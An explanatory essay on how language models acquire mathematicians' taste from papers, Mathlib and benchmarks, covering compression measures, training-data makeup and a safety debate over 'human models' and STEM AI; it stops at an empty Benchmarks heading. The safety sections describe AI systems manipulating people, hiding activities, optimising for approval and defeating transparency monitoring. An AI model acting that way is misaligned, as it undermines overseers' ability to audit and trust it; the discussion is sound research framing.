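# How language models absorb human mathematical taste from papers, formal libraries and benchmarks

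## What mathematical taste is and how a language model could learn it

Mathematical taste is the set of judgments by which mathematicians choose problems, definitions, statements and proofs among the many that would be correct. They can use logic to check whether a proof is valid, but they must judge for themselves whether the theorem was worth proving. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mathematics from papers, textbooks and computer-checked libraries, which people wrote because they thought the material worth recording. A model could therefore learn people's sense of what matters along with the mathematics. Researchers have begun to measure how much of this taste models learn, and in what form.

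### Truth without interest

A machine can produce true mathematical statements forever by starting from the axioms, the assumptions that a theory takes for granted, and repeatedly applying every permitted rule of deduction to them and to the results. Researchers in the 1950s called this the "British Museum algorithm", and as Gangloff notes in *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026), it yields almost nothing that anyone would call mathematics.

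In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) give an example they call silly. It starts with *k* statements and joins them in pairs with "and", then joins the results in pairs, and so on. Ignoring small factors, the number of statements grows from *k* to *k*², *k*⁴ and *k*⁸, reaching *k* to the power 2^*j* after *j* rounds. Ten true statements become about 10³² after five rounds, all of them true but none adding anything to the original ten.

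In 1908, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that anybody can make new combinations of known mathematical objects, but most would be of no interest, so creating means avoiding the useless ones. He added that a good mathematician does not sort through many candidates, because the useless combinations mostly never come to mind. The rules behind this choice seemed to him so subtle that people feel them more than they formulate them. He could not imagine applying them mechanically, as people now try to do when they use a language model to rank theorems.

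### The four choices

Mathematicians are unusually free to choose their problems. Von Neumann (1947), in *The Mathematician*, compared mathematics with theoretical physics, where an important problem is usually a contradiction that somebody must resolve. A mathematician who gets stuck can turn to something else. Von Neumann concluded that the criteria for choosing problems and for judging success are "mainly aesthetical". By these criteria, a good problem is easy to state and very hard to approach until some surprising twist makes the approach easy. He also thought this freedom dangerous, because a field that has moved far from its empirical origins can break up into insignificant branches unless neighbouring fields stay closer to experience or people with very good taste guide it.

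Tao's *What is good mathematics?* gives an example of a well-chosen problem. By van der Waerden's theorem, if you colour the whole numbers with finitely many colours, some colour contains evenly spaced runs of any length you choose. The original proof gave an extremely large estimate of how far you must look to find such a run. Tao credits Paul Erdős and Pál Turán with good taste for pursuing this seemingly technical defect. It led them to conjecture what is now Szemerédi's theorem, that any set containing a positive proportion of the whole numbers has evenly spaced runs of every length.

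The same story also shows taste in proofs. After Endre Szemerédi proved the conjecture, Hillel Furstenberg looked for another proof, even though nobody needed one to know that the conjecture was true. He used ergodic theory, which studies the long-run average behaviour of changing systems. Tao calls this taste too, and the new method led to many further theorems.

The choice of statement is less visible. A theorem usually has close relatives, such as a special case, a weaker version or a generalisation that takes one more line to prove. These may all have nearly the same proof, and somebody has to choose which one to call the theorem. The English number theorist G. H. Hardy asked for generality and depth. His example of a fact without generality was that, apart from trivial cases, 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers that are whole multiples of their own reversals (8712 = 4 × 2178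 and 9801 = 9 × 1089). This is true but leads to no further mathematics. Hardy found depth harder to define. He pictured mathematical ideas in layers and called a result deep if proving it requires ideas from below the layer in which it is stated. By that measure the infinity of the primes is very important but not deep, since one can prove it using only divisibility. An estimate of how many primes lie below a given number is much deeper, because it needs the theory of functions.

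New definitions are especially hard to judge. A good definition shortens later proofs by naming a recurring idea, but those proofs do not yet exist when a mathematician introduces it. Gangloff finds that mathematicians value theorems for their content and definitions for what they make possible.

### How far mathematicians agree

Tao's essay gives an open-ended list of 21 qualities that "good mathematics" could refer to. Taste is the tenth, in a narrower sense than the one used here. Tao means a research goal that is interesting in itself and bears on important questions. He sees no agreed ranking of the qualities, because a young field may need conjectures while a cluttered one needs a theory, schools attract like-minded people, and mathematicians are good at different things. But he tentatively conjectures that mathematics that is good in one of these senses tends to lead to mathematics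 that is good in the others, so there may be a universal notion of quality.

In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, Gowers distinguishes between problem-solvers, who seek to understand mathematics mainly so they can solve problems, and theory-builders, whose main goal is understanding. Erdős, a problem-solver, left behind an enormous stock of problems. The geometer Michael Atiyah, a theory-builder, said that he had practically never set out with a particular goal other than understanding. Most mathematicians are somewhere in between, but Gowers noticed that the theory-building subjects were more fashionable and that their practitioners tended to regard them as the core of mathematics, so some of what mathematicians consider important reflects fashion.

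Gowers also suggests thinking less about the intrinsic interest of a result than about how well mathematicians can pass it on. One of Erdős's best-known theorems concerns networks in which every pair of points is joined by a red or blue link. He showed that such a network can have about 2^(*k*/2) points and still contain no group of *k* points joined entirely in one colour. He proved this by colouring the links at random, a method that a reader could not learn from the statement alone. According to Gowers, the theorem is famous because it taught people to use random choice as a method, not because it was difficult, had applications or settled a long-standing problem.

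The computer scientist Peter Shor offered a harder test in a comment on Woit's blog post *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* (2022). The test is whether an established theorem in one field turns out to be exactly the tool that another field needs. Shor could think of almost no other sure sign that a research direction had been worthwhile, but this one comes years late.

For these reasons, a single score captures taste poorly. Most studies measure only one part of it, interestingness, which is how much people think a problem, theorem or definition deserves attention. Even a model that matches mathematicians' average rating of interestingness may not match the ratings of any individual mathematician.

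### How a language model learns mathematics

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that could come next. During training, it processes real text and receives a penalty of −log *p* at each step, where *p* is the probability it gave the actual next word. The penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. An automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, and this repeats over trillions of words.

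The penalty doesn't depend on truth or importance, so whatever helps prediction can end up in the parameters. Eric Lehman, another commenter on Woit's post, gave the example of a small model that learns from true sentences such as "California is west of Nevada". The model comes to contain a kind of map, because a map is a compact way to predict the sentences. The equivalent of the map for mathematical writing is much less obvious.

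Developers usually add a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to high rewards. For mathematics, the simplest version uses problems with known answers. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer against the known one, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This teaches a model to solve problems, but people still have to choose them. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that nobody knows the right reward for exploration. Rewarding a system for reaching anything new works in a maze, but in mathematics only some new things are interesting. Gangloff similarly observes that two systems that succeeded in 2026 were pursuing objectives people had already fixed. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and Claude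 wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, largely on its own.

A proof assistant is a program that checks whole proofs and accepts one only if every step follows by the rules. The author has to write the proof in a formal language and can't justify a step with "clearly" or "it is easy to see", as in an ordinary paper. Lean is the most important proof assistant here. A formal library is a collection of definitions and theorems in such a language. Lean's main library, Mathlib, is written by many volunteers and holds hundreds of thousands of definitions, lemmas and theorems. It is large enough that *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a stand-in for human mathematics as a whole.

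Developers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing systems. Experts wrote the benchmark FrontierMath to test the limits of AI systems. Another, First Proof, consists of ten problems that mathematicians had met in their own research and whose solutions they had withheld. Benchmarks often shape training too, because developers work on what they measure. A problem's inclusion in a benchmark is therefore a selection record, a trace of a human choice about what matters, like a theorem's name, a citation or a mention in a paper's introduction.

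### Three things a model might have learned

A language model asked to rate theorems is called a language-model judge. If its ranking of a hundred theorems is close to that of mathematicians, there are at least three possible explanations.

A language model may have learned patterns in the mathematics itself. On this view, some results stand out for reasons that people from any culture could find in the network of proofs. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest a measure they call efficiency, *E* = *m*/*l*, where *m* is the complexity of the simplest proof of a statement and *l* is the length of the statement. A short theorem with an unavoidably long proof scores high because quoting it saves a lot of work.

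Aksenov and colleagues go further, arguing that human mathematics as a whole has a recognisable shape because it compresses well. They compare it to the decimal system, where a few names (ten, a hundred, a thousand) let people write enormous numbers with a few symbols. In Mathlib, they compared the length of each entry as written with its length after replacing every defined term by its full definition. The written length hardly changes from the shallow layers of the library to the deep ones, while the expanded length grows exponentially with depth and reaches about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols for the longest entry. This fits a toy model in which a sparse set of names exponentially extends what short expressions can describe. It does not fit one in which the order of symbols matters and even a generous supply of names extends this only linearly. Because Mathlib contains only mathematics that people had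 already chosen, the contrast with unchosen mathematics rests on the toy models, not on a measured sample. If patterns of this kind explain a language model's judgments, measurements taken from statements and proofs alone should reproduce those judgments, including on new results that nobody has discussed yet.

A model might instead only know the canon, the results that people teach, survey and list as landmarks. It can know that the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is famous, just as it knows that Paris is the capital of France, without understanding why the inequality is famous. Results also become famous for reasons other than merit. Gangloff mentions that a well-known author's result attracts citations more easily than an equally interesting one by somebody obscure, and that a curriculum may include a theorem because it is easy to teach. A model that relies on fame would do well on landmarks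 and worse on results of similar quality that have no reputation.

The language model may instead have learned about mathematicians. A human model is knowledge inside an AI system that lets it predict what people think, prefer or do. A model of the community is a human model of mathematicians, covering what they value, how they differ and how they would react. We can test for this by keeping the theorem fixed and changing the reader. If a system correctly predicts that one mathematician will be delighted by a result and another will be indifferent, neither the theorem's structure nor its fame can explain the difference, since both are the same in the two cases. A crude stereotype about combinatorialists and geometers might be enough to pass an easy version of this test, so a better version uses individuals who depart from the habits of their field.

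These explanations are compatible, and Lehman drew on more than one in his comments. He thought a model might learn from very wide reading which characteristics useful mathematics has had in the past. He also thought the pressure to imitate mathematical writing would make a model reproduce some of the thinking of the people who wrote it.

Gangloff points out that mathematicians who share an education and a canon may agree because of something in the results or because they have learned to value the same things, and agreement alone cannot show which. He proposes checking how far the agreement extends to other libraries, communities and periods, but concedes that every judge available for such a test is a human doing mathematics today. The problem is probably worse for language models, since they are trained on what those people wrote.

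Some AI safety researchers have proposed systems that know mathematics or science but as little as possible about people, hoping they would be less able to manipulate anyone. Such a system could have mathematical taste if taste comes from patterns in mathematics. But if taste depends on a model of the mathematical community, a system that learns which mathematics matters also learns some of the information about people that the proposal is meant to exclude.

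## The argument that learning mathematics means learning about mathematicians

A language model could learn about mathematicians even if nobody set out to teach it about them. The argument starts from the training penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the text that came next. At most points in a mathematical text, a vast number of true statements could follow, and the writer picks one of the few that seem worth writing. A model that can tell which these are gets a smaller penalty, so training favours whatever knowledge distinguishes them. The argument concludes that this must be knowledge about people, since people chose the statements.

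The steps leading to the conclusion are hard to dispute, but the conclusion is doubtful because a model might predict what people selected without learning about mathematicians.

### What the selection is worth

To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose that 2²⁰ provable statements (about a million) would fit at some point in a textbook, but mathematicians would only ever write 2⁵ of them (32), each equally often. Using base-2 logarithms gives the penalty in bits, where one bit corresponds to halving the number of possibilities.

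A predictor that can identify provable statements, but not which of them people write, can only spread its probability evenly over the million. It gives the actual statement a probability of 2⁻²⁰, for a penalty of 20 bits. A predictor that can also identify the 32 gives the actual statement a probability of 2⁻⁵, for a penalty of 5 bits. The 15-bit difference is the training signal that rewards taste. In general, if *N* statements are provable and people choose evenly among *n* of them, identifying those *n* reduces the penalty by log₂(*N*/*n*) bits.

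Partial knowledge also helps. A model that can narrow the million statements down to 2¹² candidates (4,096) has a penalty of 12 bits, so it has already gained 8 of the 15 bits. If a model instead puts half its probability on the right 32 statements and spreads the other half over the whole million, its penalty is about 6 bits, only one more than if it had put all its probability on those 32.

Number theory has a real example of roughly this size. Dirichlet proved in 1837 that there are infinitely many primes of the form *an* + *b* whenever *a* and *b* have no common factor. If *a* is at most 1,000 and *b* is smaller than *a*, this gives about 304,000 true sentences like "There are infinitely many primes of the form 4*n* + 3". Hardly anyone would write the one about 846*n* + 5. If an elementary textbook would use only, say, four of these sentences, knowing which four saves about 16 bits in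 predicting one of them. A model can also learn to finish the sentence with "4*n* + 3" long before it can prove anything about primes, because the usual choices are much easier to learn than a general method for telling true statements from false ones.

Training rewards a model for predicting what people write, which isn't quite the same as what they admire. Textbooks contain many routine lemmas that few people admire, and the model has to predict those too.

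### How a model could earn the bits

The sentence about 4*n* + 3 also shows why the argument's conclusion doesn't follow. One model might predict it from the mathematics alone. The numbers are small, and a slight change to Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes proves the result, whereas the general theorem needs much more advanced methods. The rule "expect small numbers and a short proof" isn't about people. Another model might simply have seen the sentence thousands of times, since it is a standard exercise. A third might have worked out that people writing introductory books want something beginners can prove in half a page, and might expect someone writing a graduate text to state Dirichlet's theorem instead.

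These models get the same penalty if they give the same probability to the same words. A developer who sees the penalty fall from 20 bits to 5 knows that the model has learned something about the selection, but not whether it has learned about mathematical structure, famous results or mathematicians.

Telling one mathematician from another may account for only a small part of the saving. Suppose the 32 statements divide evenly between two authors in the same field, one who likes explicit constructions and one who is content to show that something exists. A model that doesn't distinguish between them has a penalty of 5 bits. If it can identify the book's author from earlier chapters, only 16 statements remain, and the penalty is 4 bits. Distinguishing the authors here saves one bit, compared with 15 bits from knowledge that could be entirely impersonal. Even that one bit might come from a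 pattern in the text, because constructions tend to follow other constructions.

Saving one bit per theorem still adds up over a large body of text, so training does push a language model to learn about individual mathematicians once it has learned easier ways to reduce its prediction error. This is a reason to expect the model to have some knowledge of the mathematical community, but a low prediction error doesn't prove that it does. Testing what models can infer about the author of an unsigned text gives more direct evidence.

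### The case against human models

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, explained why safety researchers might want to avoid giving this sort of knowledge to future systems with general intelligence. Many plans for making such systems safe involve inferring people's wishes from their words, actions and approval. But approval is only a stand-in for what people would want on reflection, and a system that optimises for approval may drift away from what they would want.

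Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is a system that designs a public transport network for a new city. The developers test it on invented cities, and its designs look good and come with supporting figures and arguments. If the system knows about transport but nothing about people, a design that looks good probably is good, because the system had no way to aim for what looks good to people. A system that has also learned what people find convincing might have found a design that convinces them but doesn't work. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. The student's marks go up, but they become a worse measure of how well the student knows the subject.

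Kumar and Garrabrant describe the problem as the loss of an independent audit, because the system already has information about how the people checking its design judge. Leaving out human models doesn't completely solve this, since developers who reject bad-looking designs and then adjust the system are also selecting for designs that look good to them. However, they expect this pressure to be weaker than optimisation inside the system.

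In mathematics, this argument applies more to taste than to truth. A proof assistant applies the same rules however much a system knows about its readers, so it provides an independent check on proofs, although people still need to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. There is no similar check on whether a result is interesting. If a system learns from mathematicians' ratings and then presents a new theory that they rate highly, the theory might be valuable, or it might only have the features that earn high ratings on a first reading. Shor's test of whether another field eventually needs the result would be more independent, but it takes years.

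Kumar and Garrabrant also worried about manipulation. A system with a good psychological model of people could more easily guess what mistakes they might make, hide its activities from them or talk them into things. They thought that only a small design change separates a system that models people accurately from one that uses the model to manipulate them. They were also worried about ordinary bugs. A programming error that reversed the sign of a system's goal would do much less harm if the goal had been to solve puzzles than if it had been to satisfy human preferences.

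They didn't consider these arguments decisive and listed several difficulties. One was that it isn't obvious how a superhuman theorem prover that knows nothing about people would help bring about a good future. Another, more relevant here, was that information about humans gets in anyway. A transport network is for people, so the task is hard to specify without describing them. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them.

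Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI system trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video that people made. Mathematics offers both kinds of training material. A program can generate endless true theorems without any human choosing them, but such a collection may be almost entirely worthless, as the example of joining statements with "and" shows. Papers and textbooks contain the theorems worth having because people chose them. Anyone who wants a system to have taste without a human model must either find another source of taste or use those choices and hope that they reveal little about people.

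### STEM AI and the people in the textbooks

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes STEM AI, a training scheme based on the same idea. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to make sure that it never reasons about anything outside those problems.

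Hubinger found several weaknesses in the scheme. A model that really pursued the goal of solving science problems as well as possible would probably come into conflict with people, because some intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, are useful for almost any goal. The hope is that a model that never considers the world outside its sandbox wouldn't develop such aims in practice, but it could still build other models that do consider the outside world.

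The scheme also limits what the system can be used for. Hubinger thought advances in areas such as protein folding might be valuable enough to make up for this. But a STEM AI couldn't help researchers make later AI systems safe for people, because its safety depends on not thinking about people. It might therefore speed up the development of powerful technology, including more advanced AI, without making that AI any safer.

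In 2020 it was also unclear how well machine learning would do on science problems compared with language. Since then, some of the most impressive mathematical results have come from general-purpose language models. Barkeshli and colleagues mention that Google DeepMind's Gemini and an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They contrast such systems with Minimo, which starts from a simple formal framework for arithmetic and uses a language model trained only on statements and proofs that the system produced itself. Minimo comes much closer to mathematics without people, but by April 2026 it had discovered and proved theorems only in elementary topics. For now, a developer who insisted on training without human mathematics would end up with a much less capable system.

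The obvious objection to a less strict version of STEM AI is that people write the textbooks. A textbook contains word problems about trains and shopping, names of theorems, historical remarks and acknowledgements. It may also warn that students often forget to check a certain condition, and the model can learn from this where human reasoning tends to fail. That is the kind of knowledge that worried Kumar and Garrabrant.

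A developer could remove most of this by training on a formal library and replacing every name with a number. But the choice of theorems would remain, because removing it would mean removing the mathematics. Suppose the library has 300,000 theorems and each carries the 15 bits from the earlier example. A perfect predictor of the selection would then save 4.5 million bits, or about 560 kilobytes, roughly the size of a novel in plain text. A model wouldn't necessarily have to store that much information, because if a short rule describes the selection well, applying it to every theorem would save most of those bits.

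A defender of STEM AI can reply that learning a little about people from mathematics doesn't necessarily make a model dangerous. A system that infers that people count in tens and like short statements is still far from knowing how to deceive a government official. The danger depends on which facts about people a model can infer from the mathematics, and formal libraries look safer than ordinary papers in this respect. Papers leave out steps that readers will accept without checking, so a model that learns to write papers also learns what readers don't check. In a formal library, the computer checks every step, so a model has less opportunity to learn this.

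This reply is reasonable as far as manipulation goes, but the leak also makes monitoring harder. STEM AI is attractive partly because a transparency tool would only have to detect whether the model is thinking about people at all, which should be easier than telling helpful thoughts about people from manipulative ones. But if a model chooses its lemmas by predicting what mathematicians would like, thinking about people is part of its ordinary work, and the tool would have to make the harder distinction.

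### Taste as compression

These difficulties would mostly disappear if taste came from the mathematics itself. The most developed proposal of this kind is the compression thesis of Aksenov and colleagues, which is based on nested definitions.

A definition is nested if it uses terms that have their own definitions. The *wrapped length* of a Mathlib entry is its length as written, counting each defined term as one symbol. Its *unwrapped length* is its length after expanding every definition down to basic symbols. Its *depth* is the largest number of expansions in a row needed to reach those symbols.

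For example, suppose entry A consists of three basic symbols, entry B uses A twice and one basic symbol, and entry C uses B twice and A once. All three have a wrapped length of 3, but their unwrapped lengths are 3 for A, 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 for B and 2 × 7 + 3 = 17 for C. An entry's unwrapped length is the sum of the unwrapped lengths of the things it uses, with each counted as many times as it is used.

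Aksenov and colleagues measured a version of Mathlib with about 464,000 entries. The typical wrapped length stayed between about 50 and 120 symbols down to a depth of around 300, while the typical unwrapped length roughly doubled with each layer. Unwrapped length also grew with wrapped length, by a factor of about 1.3 for every additional written symbol. Some very short entries expand enormously, including one with a wrapped length of only 7 that unwraps to about 10⁴⁸ basic symbols.

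Names shorten statements much more in one of the toy models than in the other because the first has far fewer possible statements. A "statement" in these models is a string of symbols. With two symbols, there are only 21 different strings of length 20 if order doesn't matter, but 2²⁰ if it does. When order matters, a modest supply of names can shorten only a tiny fraction of the strings.

Because Mathlib resembles the model in which names work well, Aksenov and colleagues concluded that the number of statements in human mathematics grows much more slowly with length than the number in all of formal mathematics. Barkeshli and colleagues call human mathematics a "ribbon" for this reason. Truths outside the ribbon include "this long logical formula has no solution", for a formula with no particular pattern. Few people would want to read the proofs of such statements, and Aksenov and colleagues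 argue from standard assumptions about computational difficulty that no system of definitions could make those proofs short in general.

If this is right, a system could acquire part of mathematicians' taste without learning anything about mathematicians. Aksenov and colleagues think that compressible mathematics suits humans because we can't remember many definitions and don't like to do more work than necessary, but any reasoner with limited memory and time has the same problem. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that even an AI agent a billion times faster than a person couldn't deal with a proof of 10¹⁰⁰ steps. It would also have to stick to mathematics where definitions make proofs short, and might come to prefer the same kind of mathematics as we do.

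### Which compressible mathematics?

To explain taste fully, compressibility would have to narrow the million provable statements in the earlier example to the 32 that people write, a reduction of 15 bits. If it narrowed them only to 4,096, it would account for 8 of those bits, and something else would have to explain the other 7.

Something else is probably needed, because worthless mathematics can compress well too. One example is the collection, described earlier, of true statements joined in pairs with "and", round after round. If we name each new statement, its wrapped length is always 3, for two names and an "and". Its unwrapped length is 3 after one round, then 7, then 15, roughly doubling each time. Mathlib also has a constant wrapped length and an unwrapped length that doubles with each layer. The collection lacks the third pattern found in Mathlib, a relation between the two lengths,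 because its wrapped lengths are all equal. Still, it shows that a library can have a deep and efficient hierarchy of names without containing anything of interest.

One of the scores that Aksenov and colleagues propose for guiding AI agents fails on the same example. The score, which they call "taste", is an entry's unwrapped length divided by its wrapped length. If we score the joined statements without their proofs, one from the tenth round gets 2,047/3, or about 680, and the score keeps rising with each further round. Aksenov and colleagues recognize that an agent following this score could pursue abstraction for its own sake, and they suggest using it only as one part of the agent's guidance.

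Another of their scores, "interest", is the wrapped length of a theorem's proof divided by the wrapped length of its statement, which is close to the efficiency measure of Barkeshli and colleagues. Aksenov and colleagues found a way to cheat this score. Their example is the theorem that a given formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than *k* symbols. If *k* is a huge number with a short description, the statement is short. But the logician Pavel Pudlák showed that for any sufficiently rich and consistent system, the length of the proof must grow at least as fast as the square root of *k*, so the score is huge. Every such *k* gives another high-scoring theorem, though few mathematicians would care about any particular one.

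To exclude such curiosities, Aksenov and colleagues suggest also considering how much other valuable mathematics depends on a result. Their method adapts PageRank, the algorithm that Google used to rank web pages. A random walker moves around the library, usually going from an entry to something that the entry uses, and occasionally jumping to another entry, favoring those with high scores. Entries rank higher the more often the walker visits them. Aksenov and colleagues did not compute this ranking for Mathlib, and a related study suggests that it may be hard to get right. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 8.4 million links between about 308,000 Mathlib entries and finds that the most central entries reflect the infrastructure of the Lean language rather than mathematical relevance. The jumps to high-scoring entries might correct for this, but only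 if the scores are good.

Aksenov and colleagues didn't compare any of their scores with human judgments of interest, and say that a systematic study is still needed. Gangloff has since found that the ratio of proof length to statement length partly predicts which theorems people single out. It ranks a theorem that Mathlib's contributors list as a main result above an unlisted one in the same subfield 68.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A combination of many features reaches 78.3%.

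Another problem with using compression to explain human choices is that a definition's value depends on what else is in the library. Barkeshli and colleagues discuss a formula from work on program synthesis that calculates this value as the length of the library without the definition, minus the length of the definition, minus the length of the library after it is rewritten to use the new name. If an expression of 40 symbols occurs 100 times, it takes up 4,000 symbols. Defining it once and then using a one-symbol name takes 40 + 100 = 140 symbols, which saves 3,860. If the expression occurs only once, the same definition makes the library one symbol longer.

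An AI system that learned to compress Mathlib would therefore find the definitions that are useful for the theorems people have already chosen. Its sense of what is useful would depend on human history even if it never modeled a person. Aksenov and colleagues also couldn't identify which definitions account for most of the compression. Mathlib's general notion of a filter is one clear example of a definition that compresses, since it unifies many theorems about limits. But when they allowed only definition-like entries as names, these provided little compression. They regard identifying the right set as a deep open problem.

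Barkeshli and colleagues distinguish between theorems that stand out in the network of everything provable and theorems that stand out only in the part that people have explored. A system without human data could in principle find the first kind, but it would need some record of human mathematics to recognise the second, which matter only because of what people have built around them. Importance can also come from outside the network. A conjecture becomes more important when people have failed to prove it for a century, and much of mathematics exists because somebody needed it for physics. Whether a result is surprising depends on what people knew at the time.

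Barkeshli and colleagues suggest a thought experiment about how much of human mathematics is due to chance. Two groups of mathematicians can each ask an all-knowing oracle any question, but the groups can't communicate with each other. Both would learn a great deal quickly. If they ended up with similar mathematics, that would suggest that anyone who explores mathematics is led by its structure to similar results. The two groups might instead develop mathematics in different directions and stay apart. Nobody knows which would happen. Barkeshli and colleagues expect something like biological evolution, in which natural laws set strict limits but many of the results could have been different.

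If nobody could find a structural property that picks out human mathematics, they write, mathematics would be more like art or engineering, something that people design to suit their own tastes and purposes. AI systems would then have to understand us before they could discover mathematics, and to understand us fully they would need to grow up in our physical world. A STEM AI is supposed to do without that kind of knowledge.

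## What the training material records about mathematicians' choices

A language model can learn about mathematicians' choices only from its training material, and some kinds of material record much more about those choices than others. Mathematicians usually explain in a paper's introduction why the main theorem matters. A theorem in a formal library may have only a name and a one-line comment, and a benchmark problem may come with only the correct answer. Language models also wrote much of the mathematics in recent training sets, so a new model may learn part of its taste from earlier models rather than directly from mathematicians.

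### What open models train on

Most leading AI companies keep their training data secret, so the best information comes from open models whose developers publish theirs. These developers measure text in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes one at a time.

In 2023, mathematical training sets consisted mostly of text that people had written for other people. The makers of OpenWebMath filtered more than 200 billion web files down to 6.3 million documents with 14.7 billion tokens, according to *K2-V2* (2025), the technical report on an open model that used this dataset. Proof-Pile-2, also from 2023, combined OpenWebMath with research papers from arXiv and mathematical code, including formal proofs, for a total of about 55 billion tokens.

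Newer sets are larger and contain more synthetic text, meaning text written by language models. *MegaMath* (2025) describes a set of 371 billion tokens from web pages, code and synthetic text. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a model specialised in mathematics, describes a set of 346 billion tokens. This set is 46% questions and answers, 19% synthetic documents such as textbook chapters and lecture notes, and 35% web pages, about 40% of which are synthetic rewrites. Models therefore wrote at least a third of the set, and unrewritten web pages make up about a fifth.

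General-purpose models also get a lot of synthetic mathematics late in training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the training data for the open model OLMo 2. The main stage included nearly 4 million scientific papers from arXiv, totaling 20.8 billion tokens. A later stage included 21 million mathematical documents, totaling 10.7 billion tokens. The language models GPT-4o and Qwen wrote most of these documents, which average about 500 tokens, closer to the length of a worked exercise than of a paper. For the next model in the series, *Olmo 3* (2025) lists about 19 billion tokens of synthetic mathematics in a late stage of 100 billion, compared with 5 billion from scientific PDFs.

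Some developers still use mainly human mathematics. The 125-billion-token training set in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) has 11 billion tokens of arXiv papers and 6.6 billion from OpenWebMath, but about 8 billion of synthetic mathematics. Textbooks are scarce as a separate category. The textbook collection in *K2-V2* has about 4,000 documents and 42 million tokens, while MegaMath, that model's main source of mathematics, is almost 9,000 times as large. Web pages also contain lecture notes and parts of textbooks, so the real share of textbook-style material is higher.

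Synthetic training text still carries human taste, since the models that write it learned from people. But a model that writes a million exercises will probably favour the most typical topics, and a rare preference could disappear. Models also help choose which synthetic text to keep. For one part of the OLMo 2 training mix, developers filtered an existing synthetic collection with a classifier trained on GPT-4o's labels.

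### Papers and textbooks

A paper may contain dozens of true statements. The author calls one or two of them the main theorems, puts them in the introduction and explains who asked the question they address and how far earlier mathematicians got. The author labels the rest propositions, lemmas and remarks, roughly in decreasing order of importance. A model that learns to write introductions has to learn which kinds of statement belong there.

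Citations show which earlier results the author thought relevant, and the words around them often show why. An author who writes "by a celebrated theorem of" is recommending a result much more strongly than one who writes "see also". Developers sometimes remove bibliographies when preparing papers for training, but these phrases usually stay in the text.

Authors also praise results directly, and may adjust the praise to their readers. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026), a survey based on a lecture to geometers and physicists, calls one of the year's AI results "perhaps most striking to the present audience". An AI model had shown that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which roughly means that one can do geometry on it with complex numbers. A lecturer speaking to combinatorialists might have picked the unit distance problem instead. Such praise is evidence about mathematicians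 as well as theorems, because it connects a result to the people who would care about it.

Textbook authors prove some results in full, leave others as exercises and omit the rest. An exercise is usually a result that the author thinks a student can prove and will learn from, but that the book can do without. Lists of open problems can record a mathematician's judgments more explicitly. Erdős offered cash prizes for many of his problems, and the amount reflected his own view of a problem's importance or difficulty (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

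The training material mostly leaves out failed attempts. A mathematician may try ten approaches and publish the one that worked, or spend a year on a question and publish nothing. If a certain kind of theorem is missing, mathematicians may have found it boring, failed to prove it or never thought of it. These explanations have very different implications for taste, but they look the same in the training data. Surveys help a little when they record that every known method has failed on a famous problem, but few people write this about minor problems.

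### Formal libraries

The most basic record of mathematicians' choices in a formal library is the list of what it contains, but this partly reflects who volunteered. Kevin Buzzard, who formalised perfectoid spaces with Johan Commelin and Patrick Massot in 2019, points out that Mathlib has these advanced objects, for which Peter Scholze won a Fields Medal. Yet in January 2026 it had no definition of the Bessel function, which physicists use constantly, because nobody from the right community had added it. Buzzard calls the perfectoid project a marketing strategy, since it drew mainstream mathematicians to Lean. A model that treated inclusion in Mathlib as a sign of importance would badly underestimate the importance of the Bessel function.

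File and entry names record how people divide up mathematics. Li and colleagues grouped Mathlib's entries by file, by the first parts of their names, and by which entries use one another. They scored the similarity of these groupings from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Files and names agree fairly well, at 0.71, but agreement with the grouping by use is only 0.34. In about half of all cases where one entry uses another, the two belong to different name groups. The names therefore contain information about human categories that a model couldn't fully recover from the proofs.

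Contributors also choose whether to label a result a theorem or a lemma. The choice makes no difference to the proof checker, so the label is a human judgment. Li and colleagues found that, on average, other entries use a theorem 1.47 times as often as a lemma, but that many individual labels go against this pattern.

Software generates some of what looks like mathematicians' choices in Mathlib. One command turns theorems about multiplication into matching theorems about addition, so nobody selected the copies one by one. Lean also inserts 74.2% of the links between entries automatically. The fact that everything equals itself has 69,580 citations, the second-highest number in Mathlib, while the Chinese remainder theorem isn't in the top 100. A citation count in Mathlib therefore measures something quite different from a citation count in the literature.

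The documentation at the top of Mathlib's file on the infinitude of the primes, reproduced in LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Data.Nat.Prime.Infinite*, lists Euclid's theorem under the heading "Notable Theorems". This records which result mathematicians chose to highlight as clearly as a paper's introduction would, and researchers have tested whether models can predict such records. However, Li and colleagues note that formal libraries have no proper place for much of what guides mathematicians in ordinary texts, such as motivation, instructive counterexamples and analogies between fields.

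### Benchmarks

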